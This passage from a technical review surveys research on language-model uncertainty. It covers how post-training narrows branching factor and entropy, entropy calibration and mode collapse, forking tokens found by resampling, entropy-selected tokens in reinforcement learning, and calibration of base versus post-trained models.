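Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can still change course late in an answer. They cut answers from the smaller DeepSeek model at the 25th or 200th token and had the model write new continuations. Accuracy dropped at both points, but more sharply at the 200th token, which they interpret as a sign that the model had committed to a path.

The test is weak evidence that late branches are worse, and weak support for the advice to sample in parallel only near the start. If a model writes the first 200 tokens and then redraws the rest from the same distribution, the result is an ordinary sample from the model, so its average accuracy should not change. A drop must come from some difference between the two runs, such as different sampling settings or a selection of prefixes that favored good answers.

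### Giving a base model a post-trained opening

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training narrows the text mainly by making the model start differently, rather than by changing its predictions everywhere. Under this explanation, base models already produce predictable text after certain openings, such as "Sure", and post-training makes these openings much more common.

To test this, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers, but whenever its top-1 probability was low, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the next word. Most of these interventions came early. The base model's branching factor fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on MMLU. Random tokens had the opposite effect, so the fall can't be due to just any foreign text in the context.

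The experiment shows that a base model can write narrowly without any change to its own weights. It is weaker evidence about how post-training narrows a model's writing, because the smaller model could intervene repeatedly, always where the base model was most uncertain. A single fixed opening would be a cleaner test.

### Base models that become less certain

Other measurements of base models show the opposite trend. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's average entropy on text it generates with its log loss, which is its average surprisal on text people wrote. They call a model entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. Generated text tends to become incoherent if the entropy is higher than the log loss, and repetitive if it is lower. Unlike ordinary calibration, entropy calibration doesn't require right or wrong answers.

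The experiments covered 19 base models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Surprisal per token stayed about constant or fell slightly over the human continuations, while entropy per token rose over the models' own, and the gap between the two widened with length.

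The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model learns from text that people wrote, but during generation it continues its own output. As in the temperature sweep on Qwen3 models, unlikely tokens tend to lead to less certain predictions, which make the model more likely to sample another unlikely token.

A small risk of derailing at each token builds up over a long text. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per token, a derailed text never recovers, and entropy is 2 nats before derailing and 6 nats after. After 100 tokens, about 10% of texts have derailed, so the average entropy at that point is 2.4 nats. After 1,000 tokens, 63% have derailed and the average is 4.5 nats.

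Larger models might be expected to derail less often. Cao and colleagues studied this in a simplified setting where a text derails when the model produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token after training on m tokens is roughly proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely lowers the chance. There are always new rare items to see once. For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times as much data cuts the chance by a little more than half.

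Measurements in real models broadly agreed. In the newer model families, the gap between entropy and log loss scaled as model size to the power of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for code. With an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times as large still has about three quarters of the gap. Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish that the frequency of rare items explains the difference in exponents.

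### Why both trends can occur

Truncation probably explains much of the conflict. Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, which removes the unlikely tokens that would start a text drifting and excludes them from the entropy calculation. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution. A third study, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026), limited sampling to the 100 most likely tokens. Its base models generally became more predictable as the text went on, as those of Yang and colleagues did.

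The experiments with random tokens suggest that unexpected text makes a model less certain, and that the model becomes more certain again as it continues writing. A truncated sampler rarely picks unexpected tokens, so the range of likely continuations should narrow overall. Sampling from the full distribution keeps producing unexpected tokens, and the next one may come before the model has regained its earlier certainty. The studies also used different prompts and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test in which the same models continue the same prompts with and without truncation.

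Truncation and post-training both keep long texts coherent, but they also make the model cover less of the range of human text. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature or using the instruction-tuned version reduced entropy and raised log loss, meaning that the model gave less probability to what people actually wrote. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy had fallen below log loss.

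In theory, applying a temperature to whole texts, as in Mattei and Loureiro's example, can calibrate entropy without raising log loss, but it requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues replace that sum with an approximation. For each candidate token, the sampler multiplies the token's logprob by 1 + *a* and subtracts *a* times the entropy of everything that might follow. It then rescales the resulting probabilities. When *a* is positive, tokens that lead to unpredictable text become less likely, while a rare token that leads to predictable text loses less probability.

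They prove that this calibrates entropy without increasing log loss, provided that another model can accurately predict the future entropy. The proof shows that the trade-off can be avoided, but the procedure is impractical because it would require a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

### The dispute over mode collapse

In 2022, users of OpenAI's GPT-3 models posted complaints about "mode collapse", in which a model keeps returning to the same few outputs and drops alternatives its base model would have produced. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. OpenAI had trained this model to imitate highly rated answers. Before that became known, many readers of the posts blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores that reflect human preferences.

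A reply to those posts reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, did not collapse onto 97. Across several prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. But these prompts were all requests for random numbers, so the result is weak evidence about stories or poems.

Critics of the reply also objected that next-token entropy can fail to reveal a collapse in the variety of a model's output. They recalled that after OpenAI researchers trained a model too hard to write positive text, its stories all ended up at a wedding party. Such a model may have many ways to word each sentence, so its token entropy could look normal even though every story has the same ending.

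The later measurements by Yang and colleagues support one point in the reply, that reinforcement learning is often not the main cause. In one series of models, imitation of good answers reduced the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35. Reinforcement learning then reduced it only to 2.17, as did a related method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Imitation does not always have the larger effect, however. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, imitation caused a 42% drop and training on preferences a 21% drop. In the 13-billion version, the drops were 15% and 26%.

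Post-training may greatly reduce the diversity of a model's responses without removing anything useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) that much of the lost diversity came from irrelevant and unhelpful responses, which post-training suppresses. It also favors longer responses that combine information a base model would have spread over several.

Suppose a base model answers a disputed question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while its post-trained version always explains both sides. The entropy over positions falls from 0.69 nats to zero, but each reader learns more. This is a shift from distributional pluralism, which spreads views over many responses, to Overton pluralism, which puts the range of reasonable views into one.

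This defense works best for questions that call for information. One comprehensive answer doesn't help someone who wants a hundred different stories or a random number, because that user wants the spread over responses itself.

### Counting the length of the text

Average entropy per token doesn't account for the longer texts that post-trained models often write. Cheng and colleagues therefore add up the entropy at every step until the text ends, including the choice of whether to stop. They call the expected value of this sum "canopy entropy" and show that it equals the combined entropy of the text's length and content. Its exponential is the effective number of complete texts.

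They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on mathematics, code, sentence completion and stories, with 100 prompts per task and 100 texts per prompt. For stories, the results were:

| Model | Branching factor, base | Branching factor, post-trained | Canopy entropy, base (nats) | Canopy entropy, post-trained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.03 | 2.11 | 445 | 454 |
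| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.24 | 3.07 | 1,320 | 471 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.68 | 2.16 | 692 | 892 |

After post-training, the branching factor of Gemma's stories fell by three quarters, but their total entropy rose by 29% because they became longer. Dividing total entropy by average entropy per token gives a length of about 330 tokens for the base model's stories and 1,120 for the post-trained model's. Llama's stories shortened from about 660 tokens to 440, and their total entropy fell sharply. The small increase in total entropy for Qwen's stories is within the margin of error. In the other three tasks, total entropy fell for every model, in one case by 97%. Gemma's stories are the only clear case among the twelve comparisons in which post-training enlarged the set of likely texts.

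A higher total also doesn't guarantee more varied stories, since 800 extra tokens add entropy even if only the wording varies. Part of the difference in length arose because the base models sometimes continued the prompt as if it were a short passage to finish.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether, for each prompt, longer texts had higher or lower entropy per token. In base models the longer texts usually had lower entropy, which they take as a sign of redundancy. Post-training raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For code generated by Qwen, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61.

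They then measured how much the texts for one prompt differed in meaning, using the distances between vectors that represent the texts. The same increase in entropy per token went with a larger increase in this semantic diversity after post-training than before it, with slopes of 2.01 and 0.69 respectively on the scale of their statistical model. They conclude that post-trained models turn uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently.

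Although the slope was steeper for post-trained models, their texts were less varied than the base models' texts at the average entropy per token and equal length, and most post-trained models had entropy well below that average. The slope may be steeper partly because of this lower entropy. If diversity rises quickly with entropy at first and then levels off, models with low entropy will show a steeper slope whatever their training. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds with other measures of meaning and other versions of the statistical model, but comparing base and post-trained texts over the same range of entropy would test that explanation more directly.

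## Positions where one token changes the rest of the answer

The branching factor of a text doesn't show which of the model's token choices change the rest of the answer. In experiments, these choices tend to fall at high-entropy positions, where the text could most easily have gone another way. But at most high-entropy positions, the choice of token has very little effect on how the answer turns out.

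### The most uncertain fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 at a temperature of 1, and computed the entropy for each of more than a million tokens. About half the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, meaning nearly all the probability was on one token. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens.

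They then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. The tokens with the highest averages included connecting words, such as "however", "because" and "wait", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang, Yu and colleagues concluded that high-entropy tokens often set the direction of the reasoning while low-entropy tokens carry it out, so they called the high-entropy ones forking tokens. But entropy doesn't measure whether the choice of token affects what follows. Choosing between "thus" and "so" may change nothing, whereas "wait" may begin a check that uncovers a mistake.

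One test of this idea used one sampling temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another at all other positions. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at those positions improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

This pattern follows partly from how temperature works. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes almost nothing, because the top token was already nearly certain. Raising it to 2 gives the alternative a 9% chance, and mistakes soon accumulate because four in five positions are in the low-entropy group. The test shows that randomness is more useful at high-entropy positions, but it doesn't show how many of those positions affect the answer.

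### Training only on high-entropy tokens

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks whether each final result is right. Training then makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

This training left most high-entropy positions unchanged. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B, had the trained model answer questions from six benchmarks, and measured both versions' entropy at each position in those answers. The two versions shared 86.67% of the positions in their top fifth by entropy, whereas unrelated rankings would share about 20%.

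In another experiment, they compared ordinary training with training that ignored all but the top fifth of tokens by entropy.

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens (%) | AIME 2024, top fifth (%) | AIME 2025, all tokens (%) | AIME 2025, top fifth (%) | Average gain on six benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 3.0 |
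| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 0.5 |

The gains were large for the biggest model and close to zero for the smallest. Training the smallest model only on the other four fifths of the tokens made it much worse. Most of what the models learned therefore came from high-entropy tokens. This makes sense because a model can learn little at a position where only one token was likely.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, found that the result also depends on whether one picks the top fifth of tokens from each batch of answers or from each answer. They trained the 8-billion-parameter base model under fixed settings and tested it on AIME 2024. The model scored 24.4% when trained on all tokens, 19.3% when trained on the top fifth of each batch, as Wang, Yu and colleagues had done, and 32.2% when trained on the top fifth of each answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that a batch-wide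 cut keeps most tokens of long, uncertain answers, which are usually wrong, and drops most tokens of short, correct ones.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the score for training on all tokens ranged from 16.3% to 25.6% depending on the order of the problems. The drop to 19.3% could therefore be chance, but the rise to 32.2% is harder to attribute to chance. Other settings matter too, since the batch-wide cut scored 30.2% with the original training script.

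Zhao and colleagues also developed a method that gives each token a weight that falls smoothly with its entropy rank within the answer. The method scored 33.8%, compared with 25.5% when the ranks were random and 17.6% when they were reversed. Entropy therefore seems to help find tokens worth training on, but a training gain is only indirect evidence that a particular token changed an answer.

### Few high-entropy tokens do any planning

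*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies tokens by their role in a solution. It collects phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps the groups that appear in the most solutions. Any token in one of these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", counts as a planning token. All other tokens, including those in calculations, count as execution tokens.

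Most planning tokens were in the top 30% of tokens by entropy, but they made up less than a tenth of that group because planning tokens are rare. For example, if 300 of 10,000 tokens are planning tokens and 200 of those are in the top 30%, then two thirds of planning tokens are in that group, but they make up only 6.7% of its 3,000 tokens. They are nearly five times as common there as among the other 7,000 tokens, where they make up 1.4%.

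The list of connecting words from Wang, Yu and colleagues is compatible with this result because it covers the 100 tokens with the highest average entropy, whereas the top fifth of a million tokens includes 200,000 positions. Wang, Xu and colleagues say the uncertainty at many of these positions may concern only the phrasing or details of a calculation that don't alter the approach.

The figure of less than a tenth probably understates the amount of planning, because a search for common phrases will miss an unusual plan and may miss a lone "Wait". The label also doesn't establish which tokens matter, since one wrong digit can ruin a good plan. Giving planning tokens extra weight in training did raise the AIME 2024 score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 24.9% to 31.0%, but results for a Llama model were mixed.

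Two other studies suggest that the kind of token is a poor guide to its importance. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch. On AIME problems, the most common tokens there were variables, digits and operators, and on the 2024 problems 83% of the branching points fell within or just after a key step. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) looked for tokens whose probabilities changed most when the prompt included different information, such as a correct or an incorrect solution. "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore" were prominent among them, and the paper describes such words as highly substitutable.

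### Resampling the rest of the answer

A more direct test is to keep the text up to a position, add each likely next token separately, and let the model finish the answer many times from each one. The choice of token matters if the final answers differ depending on which token was added.

Suppose a model is calculating how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 11:15. It can begin its answer with any of four words. Later it writes "That is 1 hour and" and has to choose a number.

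| Position | Next token | Probability | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | "First" | 0.30 | 80% |
| Opening word | "So" | 0.25 | 80% |
| Opening word | "The" | 0.25 | 80% |
| Opening word | "To" | 0.20 | 80% |
| Number of minutes | "35" | 0.80 | 98% |
| Number of minutes | "25" | 0.20 | 8% |

The opening word has an entropy of 1.38 nats but doesn't affect the chance of a correct answer. The number has an entropy of only 0.50 nats, but depending on which number the model picks, that chance rises from 80% to 98% or falls to 8%. Top-1 probability is just as misleading here, at 0.30 for the opening word and 0.80 for the number. The same thing happened in a real answer to the soccer puzzle from Wen and colleagues, where the opening word was uncertain but harmless and the model made its mistake at a position where it was more confident.

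In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for tokens that change the rest of the answer in GPT-3.5's responses to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in the greedy answer, they sampled 30 continuations from every candidate token with a probability of at least 5% and had a second model extract the final answers. They weighted the results by the model's probabilities and used a statistical test to find places where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly. Analyzing one answer took about a million tokens.

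| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Mathematical word problems (two sets) | 27% and 30% |
| Questions requiring knowledge (two sets) | 32% and 43% |
| Finishing a story with one of two endings | 7% |

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The model's continuations most often reached the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia". After that, almost all of them ended with Mia Sara. By the end, the model gave the wrong name a probability of nearly 100%. Measuring confidence only at the final answer would miss the earlier uncertainty.

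Some of the changes occurred at unexpected places. In one mathematics problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by", and both answers were wrong.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues also checked whether abrupt changes occurred where the model's most likely token had a low probability. They found almost no correlation, and the changes were slightly more common where that probability was high. Even so, choosing a nearly certain token cannot have a large effect on the final answer. If a token has probability p, choosing it can change the chance of any final answer by at most 1 − p, because the chance beforehand is an average that already gives that token a weight of p. In the example, choosing "35" can raise the chance of a correct answer by no more than 20 percentage points, and it raises it by 18. If the test shows a large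 change just after a nearly certain token, something else must have caused it, such as sampling noise or an error in locating the change.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to whole sentences. They studied 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote to ten mathematics problems, sampling 100 continuations with and without each sentence. Of the continuations without the original sentence, they used only those whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or questioned an earlier step affected the final answers more than calculations did.

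When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. Resampling identifies choices that could have led to a different outcome. It can give a low score to a calculation that the solution needs, because the model would do that calculation in nearly every continuation once it had chosen a plan.

### Separating real forks from sampling noise

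Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations end in a certain answer, a sample of 30 may well contain that answer anywhere from 10 to 20 times. Two neighboring positions can therefore seem to differ greatly when nothing has changed. For an answer with true share q, the typical error with S continuations is

√(q(1 − q) / S)

For q = 0.5, this is 9 percentage points with 30 continuations, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000.

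Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used much larger samples in *Forking Fast* to find out how much of the apparent sensitivity is noise. They analyzed 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, token by token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and sentence by sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model. They drew 200 continuations for each candidate token, and 1,000 on two questions. As the samples grew, most of the fluctuation disappeared. The distribution of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sudden changes at only a few positions.

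They also compared independent sets of continuations from the same position. The differences between the sets shrank as the formula predicts and were within 2% of what sampling noise alone would produce. Independent draws have to behave this way, so the smoothness across neighboring positions is stronger evidence that most individual tokens have little effect on the final answer.

The earlier study's main finding holds in a narrower form. A single token can redirect an answer, but positions where this happens are rare, and small fluctuations measured with 30 continuations are not evidence of them. The study used a statistical test to guard against noise, but the researchers had to adjust it by hand because it reported too many false changes in stable answers.

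Bigelow, Zur and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the number of samples needed. Their method first locates the sudden changes, then pools the samples from neighboring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, it was about as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations without pooling. The method gave no advantage near the largest changes, and testing only every sixteenth token could miss a fork entirely. The study covers only short multiple-choice answers, with continuations of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model, so longer reasoning may behave differently.

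### How entropy limits the effect of a choice

Zhao and colleagues measure the effect of a position by its forking value, the variance of the chance of a correct final answer over the possible next tokens. In the example with the minutes, it is zero for the opening word. For the number, it is

0.8 × (0.98 − 0.80)² + 0.2 × (0.08 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.13

They prove that both entropy and top-1 probability set an upper limit on this value:

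forking value ≤ 1 − top-1 probability ≤ entropy

At a position with an entropy of 0.01 nats, the forking value is therefore at most 0.01. Entropy sets no lower limit, so a position with high entropy can have a forking value of zero. The upper limit applies only to the average over possible choices. If a token with a probability of 1% would ruin the answer, the forking value is small because the model rarely picks that token, but the answer is still ruined when it does.

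Another of their results shows why important positions must be scarce. If the model solves a problem with probability V, the forking values along an answer add up, on average, to V(1 − V), which is never more than 0.25. In the example, V is 0.8, so the total is 0.16, and the choice between "35" and "25" accounts for 81% of it. In answers of 4,000 tokens, the top fifth by entropy contains 800 positions, so their average forking value is at most about 0.0003. At that value, the choice of token typically changes the chance of success by less than 2 percentage points. The token chosen at most of these positions can't determine whether the answer is correct, though it may still change the answer's wording or method.

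Zhao and colleagues measured forking values in 400 correct and 400 incorrect answers that Qwen3-8B-Base gave to mathematics problems. They ranked the positions in each answer by entropy, sampled positions from across the ranking, and generated 48 continuations for each next token they tried. In the table, the typical change is the square root of the average forking value, in percentage points. The chance that two draws differ is the probability that sampling the next token twice gives different tokens.

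| Entropy rank within the answer | Two draws differ, correct answers | Typical change, correct answers | Two draws differ, incorrect answers | Typical change, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | 0.87 | 9.1 | 0.94 | 4.3 |
| 5–7.5% | 0.56 | 3.8 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| 10–15% | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 20–30% | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| 40–60% | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.11 | about 0 |

Within an answer, positions with higher entropy generally had larger effects. The top fifth of positions held 62% of the total forking value in correct answers and 82% in incorrect ones. The largest effects were in the top 0.25%, or about two tokens per answer. Someone who can resample only a limited number of times could therefore use entropy to choose where to start, although this evidence comes from one base model and one type of problem.

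Entropy was less useful for comparing different answers. At the same rank, incorrect answers had a wider spread of next tokens than correct ones, but the choice of token affected their chance of success less. One likely reason is that few tokens can correct an answer that has already gone wrong, even when the model has many ways to continue it.

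## Calibration before and after post-training

A top-1 probability of 0.9 works as a measure of confidence only if the model is right about 90% of the time when it gives that value. Base models often come close to this on questions that resemble their training text. Post-training usually makes a model more accurate, but its top-1 probabilities tend to rise more than its accuracy, so it becomes overconfident.

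### Why predicting text should give calibrated probabilities

In the earlier example of a token that comes next 70% of the time, the training loss was lowest when the model gave that token a probability of 0.7. The same reasoning applies to groups of predictions. Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7 on many two-option questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all these questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and this adjustment is simple, so a well-trained model should already have made it. The model only has to learn how often it is right when it is this confident, which requires little knowledge of the subject.

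Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, ran a related check on four base models, using books and scientific documents. They compared entropy, which equals the expected surprisal if the model's distribution is correct, with the actual surprisal over passages of 32 tokens. Actual surprisal was between 0 and 4% higher than entropy, whether the preceding context was 16 tokens or about 100 kilobytes long. Over that range, entropy fell by roughly 0.9 to 1.0 nats per token, and the models' predictions improved to match.

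Lufkin and colleagues point out that comparing average surprisal with average entropy is not a full test of calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position. At half the positions, the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, but it appears 80% of the time. At the other half, the model gives one token a probability of 0.8, but it appears 96% of the time. Average surprisal is 0.22 nats above the entropy at the 0.9 positions and 0.22 nats below it at the 0.8 positions, so the overall averages agree even though both probabilities are wrong.

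The result is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that base models' entropy drifts well above their log loss. That drift occurred while the models continued their own writing, whereas Lufkin and colleagues' models read only text that people had written, which is what training prepares them for.

### From the next token to the answer

A model that predicts text well can still be wrong about the world. If most texts on a subject repeat a misconception, a model calibrated to those texts will give the misconception a high probability. Calibrated next-token probabilities are also calibrated for correctness only when the text that usually follows a question contains the right answer and a single token expresses that answer. Multiple-choice questions answered by letter often meet both conditions.

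Open questions usually fail the second one, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore define calibration for groups of answers. They take any rule that sorts every possible answer to a question into groups, such as grouping by meaning, as semantic entropy does. The model's prediction is the group with the highest total probability, and its confidence is that total. The model is calibrated for this grouping if, at every confidence level c,

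P(the top group is correct | confidence = c) = c

Grouping answers by letter (A to D) gives ordinary multiple-choice calibration, and grouping them by meaning gives what Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic calibration. A model can be calibrated for one grouping but not another.

It isn't obvious why a model that learns only to predict tokens should be calibrated about meanings. One explanation starts with a simple adjustment that multiplies the probability of every answer in the top group by a factor that depends only on the confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. It relies on a proof that a model is perfectly calibrated for a grouping exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

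A language model would have to make such an adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model opens with "Paris" (0.4), "The" (0.3), "It" (0.2) or "France" (0.1), and only "It" leads to the wrong answer, Lyon. Its confidence in Paris is 0.8. Suppose that answers with this confidence are right only 70% of the time. The adjustment then has to reduce the probability of all three openings that lead to Paris and raise "It" from 0.2 to 0.3. In general, the new probability of an opening token v is proportional to

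p(v) × (1 − g(v) + f × g(v))

where g(v) is the chance that the answer will end up in the top group if it begins with v, and f is the factor, here 7/12. The model can make this change only if it has some internal estimate of where each opening leads. It doesn't need to know that Paris is correct.

A base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the groups. The argument for this condition is not a complete proof. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training removes any error the network can easily learn to correct. They also prove only that a small extra computation could represent the adjustment, not that training will find it.

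They tested the condition by attaching a small trainable component to base models from the Qwen2.5 family. The component learned to predict, from a mathematics problem alone, how often the model would give each final answer. The model was generally better calibrated where these predictions were closer to its actual answer distribution. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle someone could use it to predict poor calibration on unlabelled questions.

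### What happens with post-training and written reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning.

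| Model and answer style | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Base, short phrase or full sentence | Well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought on mathematics | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, short phrase or full sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought on school mathematics | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought on harder mathematics | Overconfident |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. They got fewer answers right, but their confidence was correspondingly lower. The wording also had little effect on calibration, which fits the idea that the model computes an estimate of its answer before it produces a particular sentence.

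Written reasoning breaks the condition, because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. The resulting underconfidence comes partly from how the study defines a prediction. It uses the most common answer among 50 sampled solutions, and the confidence is the share of solutions that reach that answer. Suppose 60% of the solutions to each problem reach the right answer and the rest make different mistakes. The most common answer is then always right, but its confidence is only 0.6, which is the chance that a single solution is right.

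Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model, to see which stage of post-training harms calibration. The base version and one trained on examples of good responses were both fairly well calibrated. A third version had also been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and its calibration was much worse. The theory predicts this, since training on examples still uses the next-token loss and DPO does not. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and earlier work had suggested the opposite.

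### The early evidence, 2022–2023

Earlier studies had typically found that language models' predictions needed adjusting to be well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Calibration generally improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

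Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. When "none of the above" replaced one of the options, both accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can therefore divide its probability well among the listed answers but fail to detect when none of them is right. Kadavath and colleagues also asked models whether their own proposed answers were true and read the probability of the "True" option. This probability was usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but was reasonably well calibrated when examples were included.

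"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports a side experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model looked badly overconfident, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different sets of questions. The paper warns that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

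In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* plotted the model's confidence in each answer option against its accuracy on part of the MMLU exam benchmark. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and post-training moved them well away from it. On the exams used elsewhere in the report, the two versions did equally well on average, so the worse calibration did not come with a loss of ability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed nine later model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

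Two months after the GPT-4 report, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, suggested getting around the problem by having the model state its confidence as a percentage. They compared this stated confidence with how often the model gave the same answer in ten samples. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4. For the last column, the model proposed four answers and gave a probability for each.

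| Questions | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better in every row, and considering several answers helped on the two harder sets. Other models gave less consistent results. For example, with a single guess, Claude 1's error on SciQ rose from 0.216 to 0.265. The comparison didn't use token probabilities directly, because several interfaces didn't provide them. Ten samples can give a confidence only in steps of 0.1, but Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

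Newer open models don't show the same advantage for stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six post-trained models on MMLU. The ECE of the models' stated percentages was between 0.41 and 0.71, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for the probabilities of the answer letters. Part of this difference comes from the method. They asked about each of the four options separately, so a model that stated 95% for every option would have an error of 0.70, since only one option in four is right. The letter probabilities avoid this because a rise for one letter means a fall for another. Tian and colleagues asked models about their own chosen answers, so the two studies measured different things. Still, stated confidence is not a dependable replacement for token probabilities.

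Later in 2023, Zhu, Xu and colleagues examined the training stages separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA 7B on examples of instructions and responses, then measured calibration on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia articles, and on MMLU. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the same examples worsened it further. Examples written by a GPT model harmed calibration more than examples written by thousands of volunteers, perhaps because the volunteers' examples were more varied. Reinforcement learning afterwards caused no significant further decline.

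This result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the model they had trained on machine-written examples, which was already poorly calibrated. They also kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a method that had limited the damage to calibration in their instruction-tuning experiments.

Their finding about instruction tuning is harder to dismiss, but it is compatible with the Mistral comparison because the next-token loss favors calibration only on text like the training examples. A model trained for three passes over a small, uniform set can fit those examples closely while its predictions on other text get worse. Nakkiran and colleagues describe a similar problem in image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Whether instruction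 tuning harms calibration may depend largely on how varied the examples are and how long training lasts.

### Why post-training sharpens the distribution

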